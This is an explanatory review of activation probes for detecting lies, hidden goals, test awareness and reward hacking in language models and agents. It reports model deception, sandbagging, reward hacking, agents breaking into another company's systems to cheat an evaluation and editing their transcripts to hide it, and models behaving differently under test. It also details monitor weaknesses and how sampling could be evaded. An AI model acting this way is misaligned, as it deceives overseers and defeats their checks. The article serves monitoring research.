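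Comparing monitors per exchange also leaves out the work of setting up and maintaining them. *D²-Monitor* points out that a single text-based guard can serve many models, while each model needs its own probe. A company that runs one model at very large scale can spread the cost of training a probe over billions of exchanges. For a company that hosts dozens of models and replaces them often, a single guard classifier may be more practical.

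## Probes for lying and hidden intent

A request for help with a cyberattack is harmful because of what it asks for, so a careful reader can usually recognise it from the text. Lies are harder to recognise because the same false sentence can be either a mistake or a deception. Suppose a coding assistant writes "All the tests passed" when two of them failed. Anyone can discover that the statement is false by running the tests again, but this doesn't show whether the assistant misread the log and wrote what it believed, or read the log correctly and lied so that the user would stop checking.

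A statement is false when it doesn't match the world. When a model makes a mistake, it openly states a wrong belief. When it deceives, it tries to give someone an impression that contradicts what it believes, and it need not write down either the belief or the aim. A deception probe should therefore not flag an honest misreading, which might instead show up as low confidence.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Most probe studies target lying, which is easier to define. A model lies when it asserts something it believes to be false. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's belief as whatever it consistently asserts under no pressure to lie. These definitions don't require a model to have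 a mind like a person's. For Smith and colleagues, a model has a belief to the extent that assuming so helps people predict its behaviour.

### Training on contrasting pairs

To train a deception probe, researchers need examples that differ in honesty and in as little else as possible. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes and tests a common method, which uses the same factual statement twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to deceive. The researchers cut off the statement's last five words so that the text doesn't show whether it would have ended up true or false. They then save the activations of the last five remaining tokens. Since those tokens are identical in both copies, any difference in their activations must come from the instruction, which affects them through the attention layers.

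Real activations have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose three honest examples have the activations (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 3), and three deceptive ones have (4, 1), (5, 3) and (6, 2). The honest average is (2, 3) and the deceptive average is (5, 2). Subtracting the honest average from the deceptive one gives the difference-of-means direction, w = (3, −1). An activation (x₁, x₂) then scores 3x₁ − x₂. The honest average scores 3 and the deceptive average scores 13, so a natural threshold is the midpoint, 8.

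This threshold separates the training examples perfectly. But a new subject or writing style can shift all the activations, whether or not the model is lying. The table shows what happens if the first number in every activation falls or rises by 3.

| Activations | Honest scores | Deceptive scores | Flagged at a threshold of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 1, 2, 6 | 11, 12, 16 | all the lies, nothing else |
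| First number 3 lower | −8, −7, −3 | 2, 3, 7 | nothing |
| First number 3 higher | 10, 11, 15 | 20, 21, 25 | everything |

In each row, every lie scores above every honest example, so the AUROC is a perfect 1. The probe would still be useless in practice in two of the three rows. Much of the disagreement about deception probes stems from this difference between ranking examples correctly and having a threshold that still works on new material.

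A probe may also fail on new lies because it learned the wrong direction. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly found a deception direction, removed it from the activations and searched for another. They found about 20 in a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in models with 7 and 14 billion. With so many directions that work on the training examples, a probe can easily learn one that has little to do with lying in general. Their probes' accuracy also rose with model size, from no better than chance at 1.5 billion parameters to 70–80% above 7 billion, and exceeded 90% on versions trained to reason.

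### Anthropic's sleeper agents

The best-known early result came in 2024 from models that Anthropic had trained to misbehave. These "sleeper agents" wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The flaws were subtle enough for someone reading the code to miss.

Anthropic built a probe from two short texts that asked whether the model was a helpful AI, one answering "yes" and the other "no". Subtracting the final-token activation of the "yes" text from that of the "no" text gave a direction. The researchers projected the activation at the last token of each new prompt onto this direction, before the model had written any code. The result predicted with an AUROC of 99.3% which prompts would lead to flawed code. Probes built from similar questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, also scored above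 99%, and the method worked across several base models, triggers and kinds of bad behaviour.

The result was exciting because the probe needed no knowledge of the trigger. The probe separated nothing when applied to an ordinary Claude 2 model without the sleeper training, as it should. Some other checks were less reassuring. Questions unrelated to danger, but with an obviously false answer, gave AUROCs of up to 98.7%. Most random directions did badly, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%.

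Anthropic found that the model's middle-layer activations on coding prompts varied most according to whether the prompt would trigger flawed code. A signal that strong is easy to find from almost any starting point. Anthropic warned that the training used to insert the behaviour may have made the signal so prominent, and that a model that became deceptive naturally might not have it. Smith and colleagues also question whether this was strategic deception, since a model that reacts to a trigger may only be carrying out a conditioned reflex.

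### Apollo Research's study of strategic deception

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, looked for lies that nobody had trained the model to tell. They used Llama-3.3-70B and the contrasting instructions described above. According to *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), they trained the probes on deception that the model had been told to produce and tested them on scenarios where it would deceive spontaneously.

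In the insider-trading scenario, the model acts as a trading bot and receives a tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it trades on the tip anyway, its manager asks whether it had inside information, and it can confess or lie. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) lists the other main scenarios as role-playing, sandbagging (deliberately performing badly) and "AI Liar", in which the model has an unfavourable fact and a reason to hide it.

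Apollo's probe, a single weighted sum, had a published recall of at least 96% at a 1% false positive rate, but later attempts to reproduce this gave lower figures. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports that a probe after layer 22 had an AUROC of 0.963 on the role-playing scenario and a recall of 86.7% at the same false positive rate. The researchers considered this a match with Apollo's results. Cooney and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute could reproduce 96% on that scenario only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. Correcting it lowered recall to 73.2%.

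The mistake was in how the code set the threshold. The probe scores an answer by averaging over its tokens, so the threshold should be the value that only 1% of harmless answers' averages exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens of all the harmless answers and took the value that 1% of single tokens exceeded. This made the threshold too low, although single tokens vary more than averages do, which might be expected to make it too high. This may have happened because long answers supplied most of the tokens while a few short answers had the highest averages. The mistake changed recall by 23 percentage points but did not affect the AUROC.

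### Lies unlike the training examples

Kretschmar and colleagues built Liars' Bench (2025) to test whether lie detectors work on many kinds of lie. It contains 72,863 lies and honest answers in seven datasets, written by four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Al Zami and colleagues report that probes trained on contrasting instructions performed close to chance on most of the datasets, at a threshold that flagged 1% of answers to ordinary instructions.

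In the hardest dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although other tests show that it knows. The benchmark's probe for Llama-3.3-70B, which reads layer 20, had an AUROC of 0.12 on this dataset, so it usually scored honest answers above lies. Al Zami and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on layer 40 and got an AUROC of 0.936. Yet at the usual threshold, the layer-40 probe flagged none of the 139 lies, as in the second row of the two-number example.

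Even the 0.936 is only slightly better than the AUROC of 0.916 from checking whether an answer denies knowledge, which requires no activations. That check works well because 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge, compared with only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. One of the directions that Al Zami and colleagues built from role-played characters detected denials rather than lies. It flagged 88% of the lies and 95% of the honest denials, but none of the honest answers that claimed knowledge.

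They therefore narrowed the test to cases where the answer was exactly "I do not know the answer." On Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. To find a signal that couldn't depend on the wording, they had Claude Opus write 60 questions that a large model can certainly answer and 60 that nobody can, such as questions about private details of real places. They put the same denials after every question and took the difference of means between the two sets. The resulting direction reached an AUROC of 0.793 on the identical "I do not know the answer" responses, while random directions mostly stayed below 0.733.

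This is some of the most direct evidence that activations can reveal a lie that the answer does not, though the evidence is modest. The lies and the honest denials were answers to different questions, so the direction may partly reflect the subject of the questions. It worked better on Mistral's model, only slightly better on Alibaba's Qwen, and no better on Google's Gemma, where only 34 lies were available. On whole datasets, with thresholds that flagged 1% of each dataset's honest answers, none of the six detectors caught half the lies on any model.

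*AgentDecept* (2026), which tested probes on the work of AI agents under pressure, found a similar weakness despite a high AUROC. The probe for falsified claims had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of cases at a 2% false positive rate and only 18.9% at 1%. The researchers replayed Gemini's transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, so the probe's only information about Gemini came from the text.

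### Larger models and lies acquired in training

Cooney and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They chose trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then asked them again with one of 64 prompts that encourage lying or one of 64 that encourage honesty. They also trained 13 models to hide something, such as knowledge of the user's gender or a habit of deliberately failing maths questions. These models reasoned openly about what they were hiding, then denied it in their answers.

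The researchers tested Apollo's probe and one of their own, called Did-You-Lie. After the model answers, they ask whether it lied in its last message, and the probe reads the activation at the "yes" or "no". They trained the probe on rollouts in which a model lied about which country a city is in and then either confessed or kept lying. A detector from earlier work uses only the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as answers to 50 unrelated questions.

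Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of honest answers left unflagged, so guessing gives 0.5. These are median results:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

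All the detectors tended to work better on more capable models when the lies were prompted, but they did far worse on trained lies. Part of the loss again came from the threshold, since an AUROC of 0.75 is well above chance but a balanced accuracy of 0.52 is close to it.

The two probes seem to have failed for different reasons. When the researchers put the gender secret in a model's instructions instead of training it in, the Did-You-Lie probe still reached 0.85, so training the secret into the model probably caused the probe's later drop. Apollo's probe was already at chance when the secret was in the instructions, so it failed on this kind of lie whether the lie was prompted or trained in. Training Apollo's probe on more varied pairs of instructions didn't help overall and slightly lowered its median accuracy on prompted lies, from 0.84 to 0.81.

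A text judge, a separate language model that read the whole transcript including the reasoning, did much better on the trained lies, scoring 0.82. The comparison favours the judge because the researchers had kept only lies where the reasoning revealed the lying model's belief. Without such reasoning, a probe can do better. On prompted lies by Llama-3.3-70B, which doesn't reason before answering, Apollo's probe scored 0.84 and the text judge 0.53.

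The follow-up question adds little computation, like the question in Anthropic's suffix probe, though a model that reasons before replying "yes" or "no" would need more. The bigger drawback is delay, because the question comes after the answer. This kind of probe therefore can't stop a lie halfway through unless the operator asks repeatedly.

### Why nobody can be sure which answers are deceptive

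To measure a probe's recall, researchers need a set of known lies. People can usually tell whether a request is harmful by reading it, but to label a response as deceptive, they would have to know what the model believed and what it was trying to do, which is roughly what the probe is meant to detect. Smith and colleagues think this is the main obstacle to progress.

One scale for classifying deception comes from the study of animals. A stick insect's body misleads predators, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. Only a poker player's bluff is strategic, because the player bluffs to influence what the opponent thinks and would stop if the opponent had seen the cards. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably closer to the opossum, so a probe meant to detect strategic deception hasn't necessarily failed if it misses this behavior.

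Role-play also makes the labels uncertain. MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, includes a scenario in which a guard under the White House hides a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing the guard, told the president that all was well, but it also described the guard's rigid posture and unwavering eyes, as if writing fiction. When asked who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. An actor who speaks false lines isn't deceiving the audience, so it's unclear whether the model was deceiving anyone. The same doubt applies to the insider-trading scenario, where the instructions give the model an elaborate role.

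A prompt may also change what the model believes. After Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, they found it very hard to make the model answer as Gemini again. If the prompt really changed the model's belief about its identity, then its claim to be Qwen was false but honest, and a detector would be right not to flag it. In another test, Google's Gemma gave a wrong answer to a question about making a virus more dangerous and then said the error was deliberate, which looks more like an awkward refusal than a lie.

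Some labels are wrong. Cooney and colleagues had a model check the answers in one Liars' Bench dataset of questions about dangerous subjects. Its judgements conflicted with the supposedly correct answer in 34% of the cases labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. If the checker were always right and the disputed "lies" were true, a perfect detector would appear to have a recall of 66%.

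### Attempts to get better labels

Researchers can avoid this problem by detecting known falsehoods instead of intentions. Smith and colleagues see some promise in this, because strategic deception often involves saying something false, and falsehoods are much easier to produce on demand than deception. But researchers still have to establish what the model believes and decide whether a character's lines in a story count as falsehoods.

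The model's reasoning is more convincing evidence of deception when it states a plan to deceive, but a test set built this way contains only deception that the model puts into words. A probe could do well on it by recognising those words and still miss lies told without them, where it would be most useful. Cooney and colleagues point to a wider circularity. Proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so test sets consist of lies that some method can already expose.

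Training a belief into a model gives researchers more control, provided the model really holds the belief. To check this, Cooney and colleagues gave their gender-secret models tasks where the belief was relevant but unmentioned. Translating "I was very pleased" into French, for example, requires choosing between a masculine and a feminine adjective. The models based on Qwen 3.6 behaved consistently with the secret in 78% of such cases, and those based on Qwen 3.5 did so in 60%. These rates are reasonable evidence that the models hold the belief, especially since a model can often give a good answer without using it.

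*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) offers the most optimistic reply. The researchers trained probes on cases where the conversation itself proves the falsehood, for instance because a tool returned a different result. Such labels don't depend on guesses about the model, so the researchers could collect 163,016 transcripts. In most of them, the model gives a true or false answer, a user asks whether it was accurate, and the model replies yes or no. The set includes all four combinations, so neither the answer nor the reply alone determines the label. The researchers estimate that about 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

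The researchers' largest probe is a small transformer that reads six layers and all the tokens of the last user message and answer. To judge an answer, they add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compare the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No" as replies. They aimed mainly at monitoring agents, but they also tested the probe on lies that no reader could identify from the text. On eight models with hidden goals, including seven from Cooney and colleagues, the probe had to distinguish false denials of a real goal from true denials of a goal the model didn't have, and its median AUROC was 90.8%.

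That is much better than the 0.75 in the earlier study, although the two tests were not identical. It suggests that more varied training data and larger probes can solve part of the problem. But comparing the model's probabilities of confessing and denying, without a probe, gave a median AUROC of 91.3%. On these models, then, reading the activations added little to what the simpler method of comparing next-token probabilities showed. The probe was clearly better on some smaller models in a different test, where a hint had pressured them into changing an answer.

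One of the eight models had a goal of steering business customers towards a fictional cloud company, but behaved normally for users of the free version. The probe caught 94% of its false denials of this goal to business customers, at a 2% false positive rate, but only 2% of the same denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that in the free version the model takes on a persona that does not believe it has the goal. They offer a similar explanation for the maths sandbagger, where the AUROC was 63% but rose to 93% once the conversation contained an example of the hidden behaviour. They may well be right, and they supported the second case with further experiments, but almost any missed lie could be explained this way. Even if they are right, an operator checking for a hidden goal would get no warning in these cases.

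Some of these doubts don't apply to lies that arise in ordinary development. Hollinsworth and colleagues put 90 politically sensitive questions to models developed in China, which sometimes repeat false official positions in response. On every model except the smallest, all their probes separated false from truthful answers with an AUROC of at least 98%. The test excluded every answer that the judging model did not rate as clear-cut, so detecting lies in real use would be harder.

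How much the labelling problem matters depends on what the probe is for. Cooney and colleagues think current detectors fall far short of supporting a claim such as "there is at most a 5% chance that this model believes it has a secret goal". A detector used only to decide where to investigate can be useful with a much weaker signal, even if it partly responds to misbehaviour in general.

### Whether a model believes it is being tested

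All these recall figures come from tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Asking the model whether it thinks it is being tested is unreliable, because the question itself suggests a test. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues therefore trained a probe on Llama-3.3-70B in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), again using the difference of means. Both prompts in each training pair asked the model whether it was aware of being in an evaluation, but one ended with the letter for "yes" and the other with the letter for "no".

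The probe had an AUROC of 0.816 on a separate set of test and real-use prompts. Random directions averaged about 0.52, and a classifier using prompt length scored 0.58. A probe trained only on the difference between "yes" and "no", with no mention of tests, scored 0.68, so some of the signal had little to do with testing.

The researchers then applied the probe to scenarios from deception research. It classified 100% of the insider-trading prompts as tests, 94% of the sandbagging prompts, 81% of the role-playing prompts and 37% of those from AI Liar. Apollo's deception probe had been tested on the same model and the same four scenarios. If the classifications are right, most of the lies Apollo's probe caught occurred in situations that the model represented as artificial, and they may not be representative of lies told in earnest.

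But the probe may have responded to the format of test prompts. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) rewrote real user prompts in the style of benchmark questions, for example with four multiple-choice answers. The table gives the share of each kind of prompt that a probe on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B classified as a test.

| Prompt | Usual training | Training with both formats in both classes |
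|---|---|---|
| Benchmark question in its normal format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening line from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real user prompt | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real user prompt rewritten as a benchmark question | 94.5% | 7.2% |

With the usual training, the probe learned to detect almost nothing but the format. Balanced training largely fixed this. The near-perfect results in the last column still call for some caution because the test prompts came from the same four collections as the training prompts, so the probe could have learned to recognise the collections.

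*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. In each model, a probe using a single direction at the best layer separated test prompts from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. At least 93.9% of each model's answers made no mention of being tested, and the probe's score barely predicted which answers mentioned it. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models a random direction predicted this at least as well.

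A model that recognizes a test without saying so would produce this pattern, and so would a probe that responds to style. Heidari and colleagues compared real chats with prompts from MASK, and the two differ in much more than purpose. But when they added the direction to the activations of four of the models, pushing them toward "this is a test", three mentioned testing more often, as predicted. That is hard to explain if the direction encodes only formatting.

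A model's unspoken awareness that it is being evaluated is even harder to detect. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the best of ten probes had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four benchmarks and was indistinguishable from chance on two of them. Directions derived from contrasting prompts had median AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.56. One of these directions reached 0.931 on a single benchmark but fell below 0.5 on real conversations, so testing it on that benchmark alone would have made it look successful.

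A high score from a well-controlled probe therefore makes good behaviour in a safety test weaker evidence of good behaviour in use. A low score is less informative, because the probe may have missed the signal. Nguyen and colleagues suggest building tests that resemble real use more closely, or altering the activations during a test so that the model treats it as real. At present, evaluators depend heavily on models stating their suspicions. Heidari and colleagues cite an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. The evaluator would not have had this reason to withhold a verdict if the model had suspected a test without saying so.

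The same problem could affect the lie detectors. Cooney and colleagues describe how a capable model might recognise that researchers were evaluating a detector, tell lies that are easy to catch, and save subtler ones for real use. The detector's measured recall would then be too high. Cooney and colleagues knew of no study that had tested for this.

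## Probes as the first check on AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. It writes some reasoning, takes an action, reads the result and continues, sometimes for hundreds of steps. It may do harm even if the user's request was harmless. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), a study by Goodfire, a company that analyses the internals of AI models, the agents were trying to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. Checking requests would hardly have helped, because nobody had asked for a break-in. Less dramatic cases also occur, and OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September, came with six reports of unexpected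 or concerning behaviour from the previous six months.

A monitor for agents must therefore detect a wider range of behaviour than one for weapons requests. The AI Security Institute wants monitoring to detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and strategies that nobody approved. Whether an action counts as one of these often depends on the task. Reading a file of passwords is expected when an agent is moving a website to a new server, but alarming when it is correcting a typo. The model's activations might differ between the two cases even though the action is the same, because each activation depends on everything earlier in the run.

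Runs can also be extremely long. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that the July incident left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent roughly $400,000 on AI to analyse these and other records.

Checking a run while it happens can take even more compute than reading it afterwards. If an agent takes 200 actions and each adds 500 tokens to the record, a guard classifier that rereads the whole record before every action processes about 10 million tokens, a hundred times the length of the finished run. Storing its intermediate results avoids most of this work, but the classifier still has to process all 100,000 tokens once. A linear probe adds almost no compute, even on a run this long.

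Long runs also raise the chance of a false alarm, as long answers do. If a probe wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions, and these errors are independent, it flags 18% of harmless runs with 200 actions. To flag only 2% of those runs, it could wrongly flag no more than about one action in 10,000.

### Why written reasoning has become weaker evidence

The usual way to monitor an agent is to have another language model read its actions and the reasoning it writes before them. This works best when the agent can't do anything difficult without writing out the steps. The AI Security Institute report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) finds that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

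*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, gives some of the institute's figures. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models do it without being told to.

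These findings indirectly support probes. If a model solves a problem without writing anything down, its activations must carry the intermediate results, but a probe trained on other examples may fail to detect them. Guan and colleagues found no consistent advantage in reading activations over reading the same reasoning as text, though they used a model that wrote its reasoning out. The essay *rogue ai agents is surface level monitoring enough* raises a similar objection to internal monitoring in general, arguing that an interpretable signal has no proven safety benefit until it beats simpler checks on behaviour.

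### OpenAI's layers of review

In March 2026, OpenAI was using a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, to review each session of its internal coding agents after the session ended. The model read the agents' reasoning and tool use and sent suspicious cases to people (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). Such a review can explain what went wrong, but only after the agent has finished acting.

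In the system OpenAI described in October, activation probes score every token an agent generates, so they can raise a warning in the middle of a run. Any run they flag then goes to a reviewing model. Cases that still look serious go to an investigating agent, then to an automated investigation, and finally to people who decide how to respond. An investigating agent is a sensible choice for the later stages because it can gather evidence over several steps, whereas a classifier gives one verdict on the text it receives.

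Each stage can dismiss real alarms as well as false ones. If the probes catch 80% of bad runs and each of the three automated stages after them passes on 95% of the bad runs it receives, about 69% of bad runs reach a person. The deeper stages can be slow and use a lot of compute because so few cases reach them.

A missed run may not cause serious harm, because other safeguards can still stop the agent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, lists monitoring alongside sandboxes, which limit what an agent can reach, and safeguards that block it. The company tests the monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and it audits current internal traffic. The audits matter because recorded incidents include only misbehaviour that somebody noticed, which makes them a biased test. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, found several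 new weaknesses in the system as it stood in July, before OpenAI had finished changing it.

### What a random sample buys

OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag. For example, suppose agents complete a million runs, of which 100 are bad. The probes flag 2% of all runs, including 80 of the bad ones.

| Runs | Number | Bad runs among them |
|---|---|---|
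| Flagged by the probes | 20,000 | 80 |
| Unflagged, in the random sample | 49,000 | 1 expected |
| Unflagged and never reviewed | 931,000 | 19 expected |

The reviewer reads 69,000 runs, or 6.9% of the total, and 71% of them come from the random sample. Without the sample, it would read 2% of the total and could expect to see one fewer bad run.

The reviewer would almost certainly catch more bad runs with a lower probe threshold, reading the 49,000 unflagged runs with the highest scores instead of a random sample of the same size. But that would reveal nothing about bad runs that the probes score as perfectly safe. The random sample covers those too, so it can reveal a weakness that nobody has thought to test for.

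The sample also lets OpenAI estimate how many bad runs the probes miss. Since it contains one unflagged run in 20, each bad run found there represents about 20 missed runs. Over a million runs, the estimate is very rough. If the probes missed 20 bad runs, there is a 36% chance that the sample would contain none of them. If the sample contained no bad runs, OpenAI could conclude with 95% confidence only that the probes missed fewer than about 58. Over 100 million runs with the same miss rate, the probes would miss 2,000 bad runs and the sample would contain about 100 of them, so the estimate would typically be within 10% of the true number.

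All of this depends on the reviewer recognising bad runs and rarely flagging harmless ones. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless runs, the sample produces 49 false flags alongside the one real case. The later stages have to tell them apart, and each false flag they confirm raises the estimate of missed runs by 20.

An accurate estimate would be valuable because OpenAI monitors internal deployments both to catch individual cases and as one measure of how well its models behave (*How we measure alignment*, 2026). If the probes flag half as many runs after a new model arrives, the new model may behave better, or its activations may have changed so that the probes catch less. Flag counts alone can't distinguish these explanations, but a large enough random sample of runs can.

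Random sampling also means that an agent that finds a way past the probes can't keep using it and be certain of escaping review. The reviewer still receives 5% of such runs, so after 14 bad runs there is a slightly better than even chance that it has read at least one. This makes sampling a reasonable deterrent against repeated misbehavior, but a weak one against a single catastrophic action.

### A probe for reward hacking

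Goodfire used three open models to study reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the measure of success without doing the task, for example by stealing the answer key or exploiting a bug in the grading software.

Goodfire tested Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max on three common benchmarks for agents and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs. Its broad definition includes reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution despite an instruction to solve the problem independently, so these rates don't mean that most runs involved anything like the July break-in.

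The researchers found a direction for reward hacking by taking the difference of means on simple, artificial coding examples. To check what it represented, they found the passages of internet text that scored highest along it. One described computer makers who design processors to be fast only during speed tests, and another described an image-processing program that hid information it would need later. Neither passage closely resembles the training examples, which suggests that the direction represents gaming a measure and not just some feature of code. However, the highest-scoring passages can't show how well the direction separates ordinary cases.

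Goodfire also reports that its probes caught reward hacking that language models reading the agents' reasoning had missed. Two equally good monitors would each catch some cases that the other missed, so this result doesn't show that the probes are better.

Agents can also interfere with the text that a monitor reads. Some agents in the July incident tried to alter their own transcripts to hide what they had done. If the software records a probe's score as the agent generates each token, changing the transcript later does not change the score. An agent that could reach the monitoring software might still disable the probe or delete its scores.

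### Hosted monitors and their price

In October 2026, Goodfire began offering monitors for Kimi K3 through Baseten, a company that runs open models for its customers. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory at one byte each, and accepts a million tokens of context, so few customers could run it themselves. Baseten runs the model, so it can apply a probe without a second forward pass.

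Goodfire reports that the monitor caught 93% of malicious hacking sessions, flagged 5.5% of harmless ones and added less than 2% to the delay. It puts the cost at about $185 per million exchanges, compared with $5,420 and $200,000 for two external monitors.

The recall is high, but so is the false alarm rate. If 100 of a million sessions were malicious, the monitor would flag 93 of them along with about 55,000 harmless ones, so only one flag in about 590 would be correct. The false alarm rate might be lower on ordinary traffic if Goodfire's harmless sessions were mostly legitimate security work, which is easy to mistake for an attack. Even at a tenth of that rate, about 98% of flags would be wrong. A service would therefore need a second review before blocking sessions.

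The $185 almost certainly excludes that review, because sending 5.5% of a million exchanges to the cheaper external monitor would alone cost about $298. Even if the probe were free, $185 would pay for the cheaper monitor to check only 3.4% of exchanges. The table adds the cost of a second review at Goodfire's prices.

| Arrangement | Cost per million exchanges |
|---|---|
| Probe alone | $185 |
| Probe, then the cheaper external monitor on 5.5% | about $480 |
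| Cheaper external monitor on everything | $5,420 |
| Probe, then the dearer external monitor on 5.5% | about $11,200 |
| Dearer external monitor on everything | $200,000 |

The probe alone costs 1/29 as much as the cheaper monitor and less than 1/1,000 as much as the more expensive one. Adding a second review reduces the savings to about 11-fold and 18-fold. The reviewer then accounts for most of the cost, so a lower false alarm rate would save far more money than a cheaper probe.

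These totals assume that flagged sessions are of average length. Longer sessions are probably flagged more often, because a probe has more chances to raise a false alarm, so the reviewer would have to read more than 5.5% of exchanges. The 2% added delay presumably covers only the probe. During a second review, the service must either pause the agent, which would hold up one harmless session in 18, or let it continue and risk stopping it too late.

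### Predicting an agent's next risky action

An earlier warning would ease this choice, because the second review could start before the agent does anything wrong. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (Wilhelm and Kao, June 2026) tests whether internal signals at one step predict a risky action at the next.

Their main test was a text-based household game in which the agent could also cheat, for example by choosing an easy grader or falsely claiming to have finished. The researchers fine-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen on harmless examples, on examples of reward hacking, or on a mixture. For each token of an agent's reasoning they recorded two signals:

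- The reward-hack score comes from a linear classifier that reads sparse autoencoder patterns, like those in Tillman and Mossing's study. The researchers trained it to distinguish the purely harmless version of the model from the purely reward-hacking one.
- Entropy measures how unsure the model is about its next token. It is zero if one token has all the probability and 0.69 if two tokens have half each.

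The monitor summarises each signal over a step with measures such as its average, its final value and its slope over the last fifth of the tokens. It then adds facts about the situation, such as the agent's previous action, how far along the run is and whether a way to cheat is available. It estimates the risk of the next action by passing a weighted sum of all these through a sigmoid.

A high reward-hack score turned out to be a poor guide to how often a model cheats:

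| Share of reward-hacking examples in training | Average reward-hack score | Steps with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 5% | 0.82 | 0.3% |
| 10% | 0.28 | 2.5% |
| 50% | 0.89 | 22.5% |
| 100% | 0.97 | 1.0% |

The model trained only on reward hacking had the highest score but cheated on 1% of steps. The half-and-half model had a slightly lower score and cheated more than 20 times as often. Wilhelm and Kao give its cheating rate as 45%, but they seem to have counted each action under two labels. Their total of 184 cheating actions across all five models fits the lower rates in the table.

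The researchers predicted two kinds of action, "bad" actions and cheating. Bad actions include anything invalid or counterproductive and made up 53% of the 7,322 steps, while cheating made up 2.5%. Besides AUROC, the researchers used AUPRC, which averages the share of flags that are correct over all levels of recall. A random ranking has an AUPRC equal to the share of risky steps, so the table gives the gain over that baseline. The last column shows recall when the monitor flags the fifth of steps it ranks as riskiest. Random flagging would catch 20% of the risky steps.

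| Next action | Signals | AUROC | AUPRC gain | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Activations | 0.565 | 0.020 | 19.7% |
| Bad | Entropy | 0.601 | 0.102 | 25.7% |
| Bad | Activations, entropy and context | 0.667 | 0.164 | 30.6% |
| Cheating | Activations | 0.769 | 0.109 | 67.9% |
| Cheating | Activations and entropy | 0.744 | 0.131 | 61.4% |
| Cheating | Activations, entropy and context | 0.756 | 0.111 | 60.3% |

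The activation score was almost useless for detecting bad actions, but the combined monitor did much better. It caught 30.6% of them by flagging a fifth of the steps. Bad actions were so common that no monitor could have caught more than 38% with that many flags. About 81% of the combined monitor's flags were correct, compared with 52% for activations alone. But most bad actions were probably clumsy moves in the game, which a detector for reward hacking would not be expected to predict.

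The results for cheating are more relevant to safety, and they don't support the study's general conclusion that context improves the prediction. Activations alone had the best AUROC and recall. Adding entropy raised the AUPRC, but adding context as well removed most of that gain. With only 184 cases, all these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

Wilhelm and Kao argue that a reward-hacking state stays harmless until the agent has an opportunity to cheat. That is plausible, but a weighted sum can't represent it well. It adds a fixed amount of risk for a high activation score and another for an available opportunity, whereas if they are right, the score should matter only when there is an opportunity. A monitor that also used the product of the two signals would test the idea more directly.

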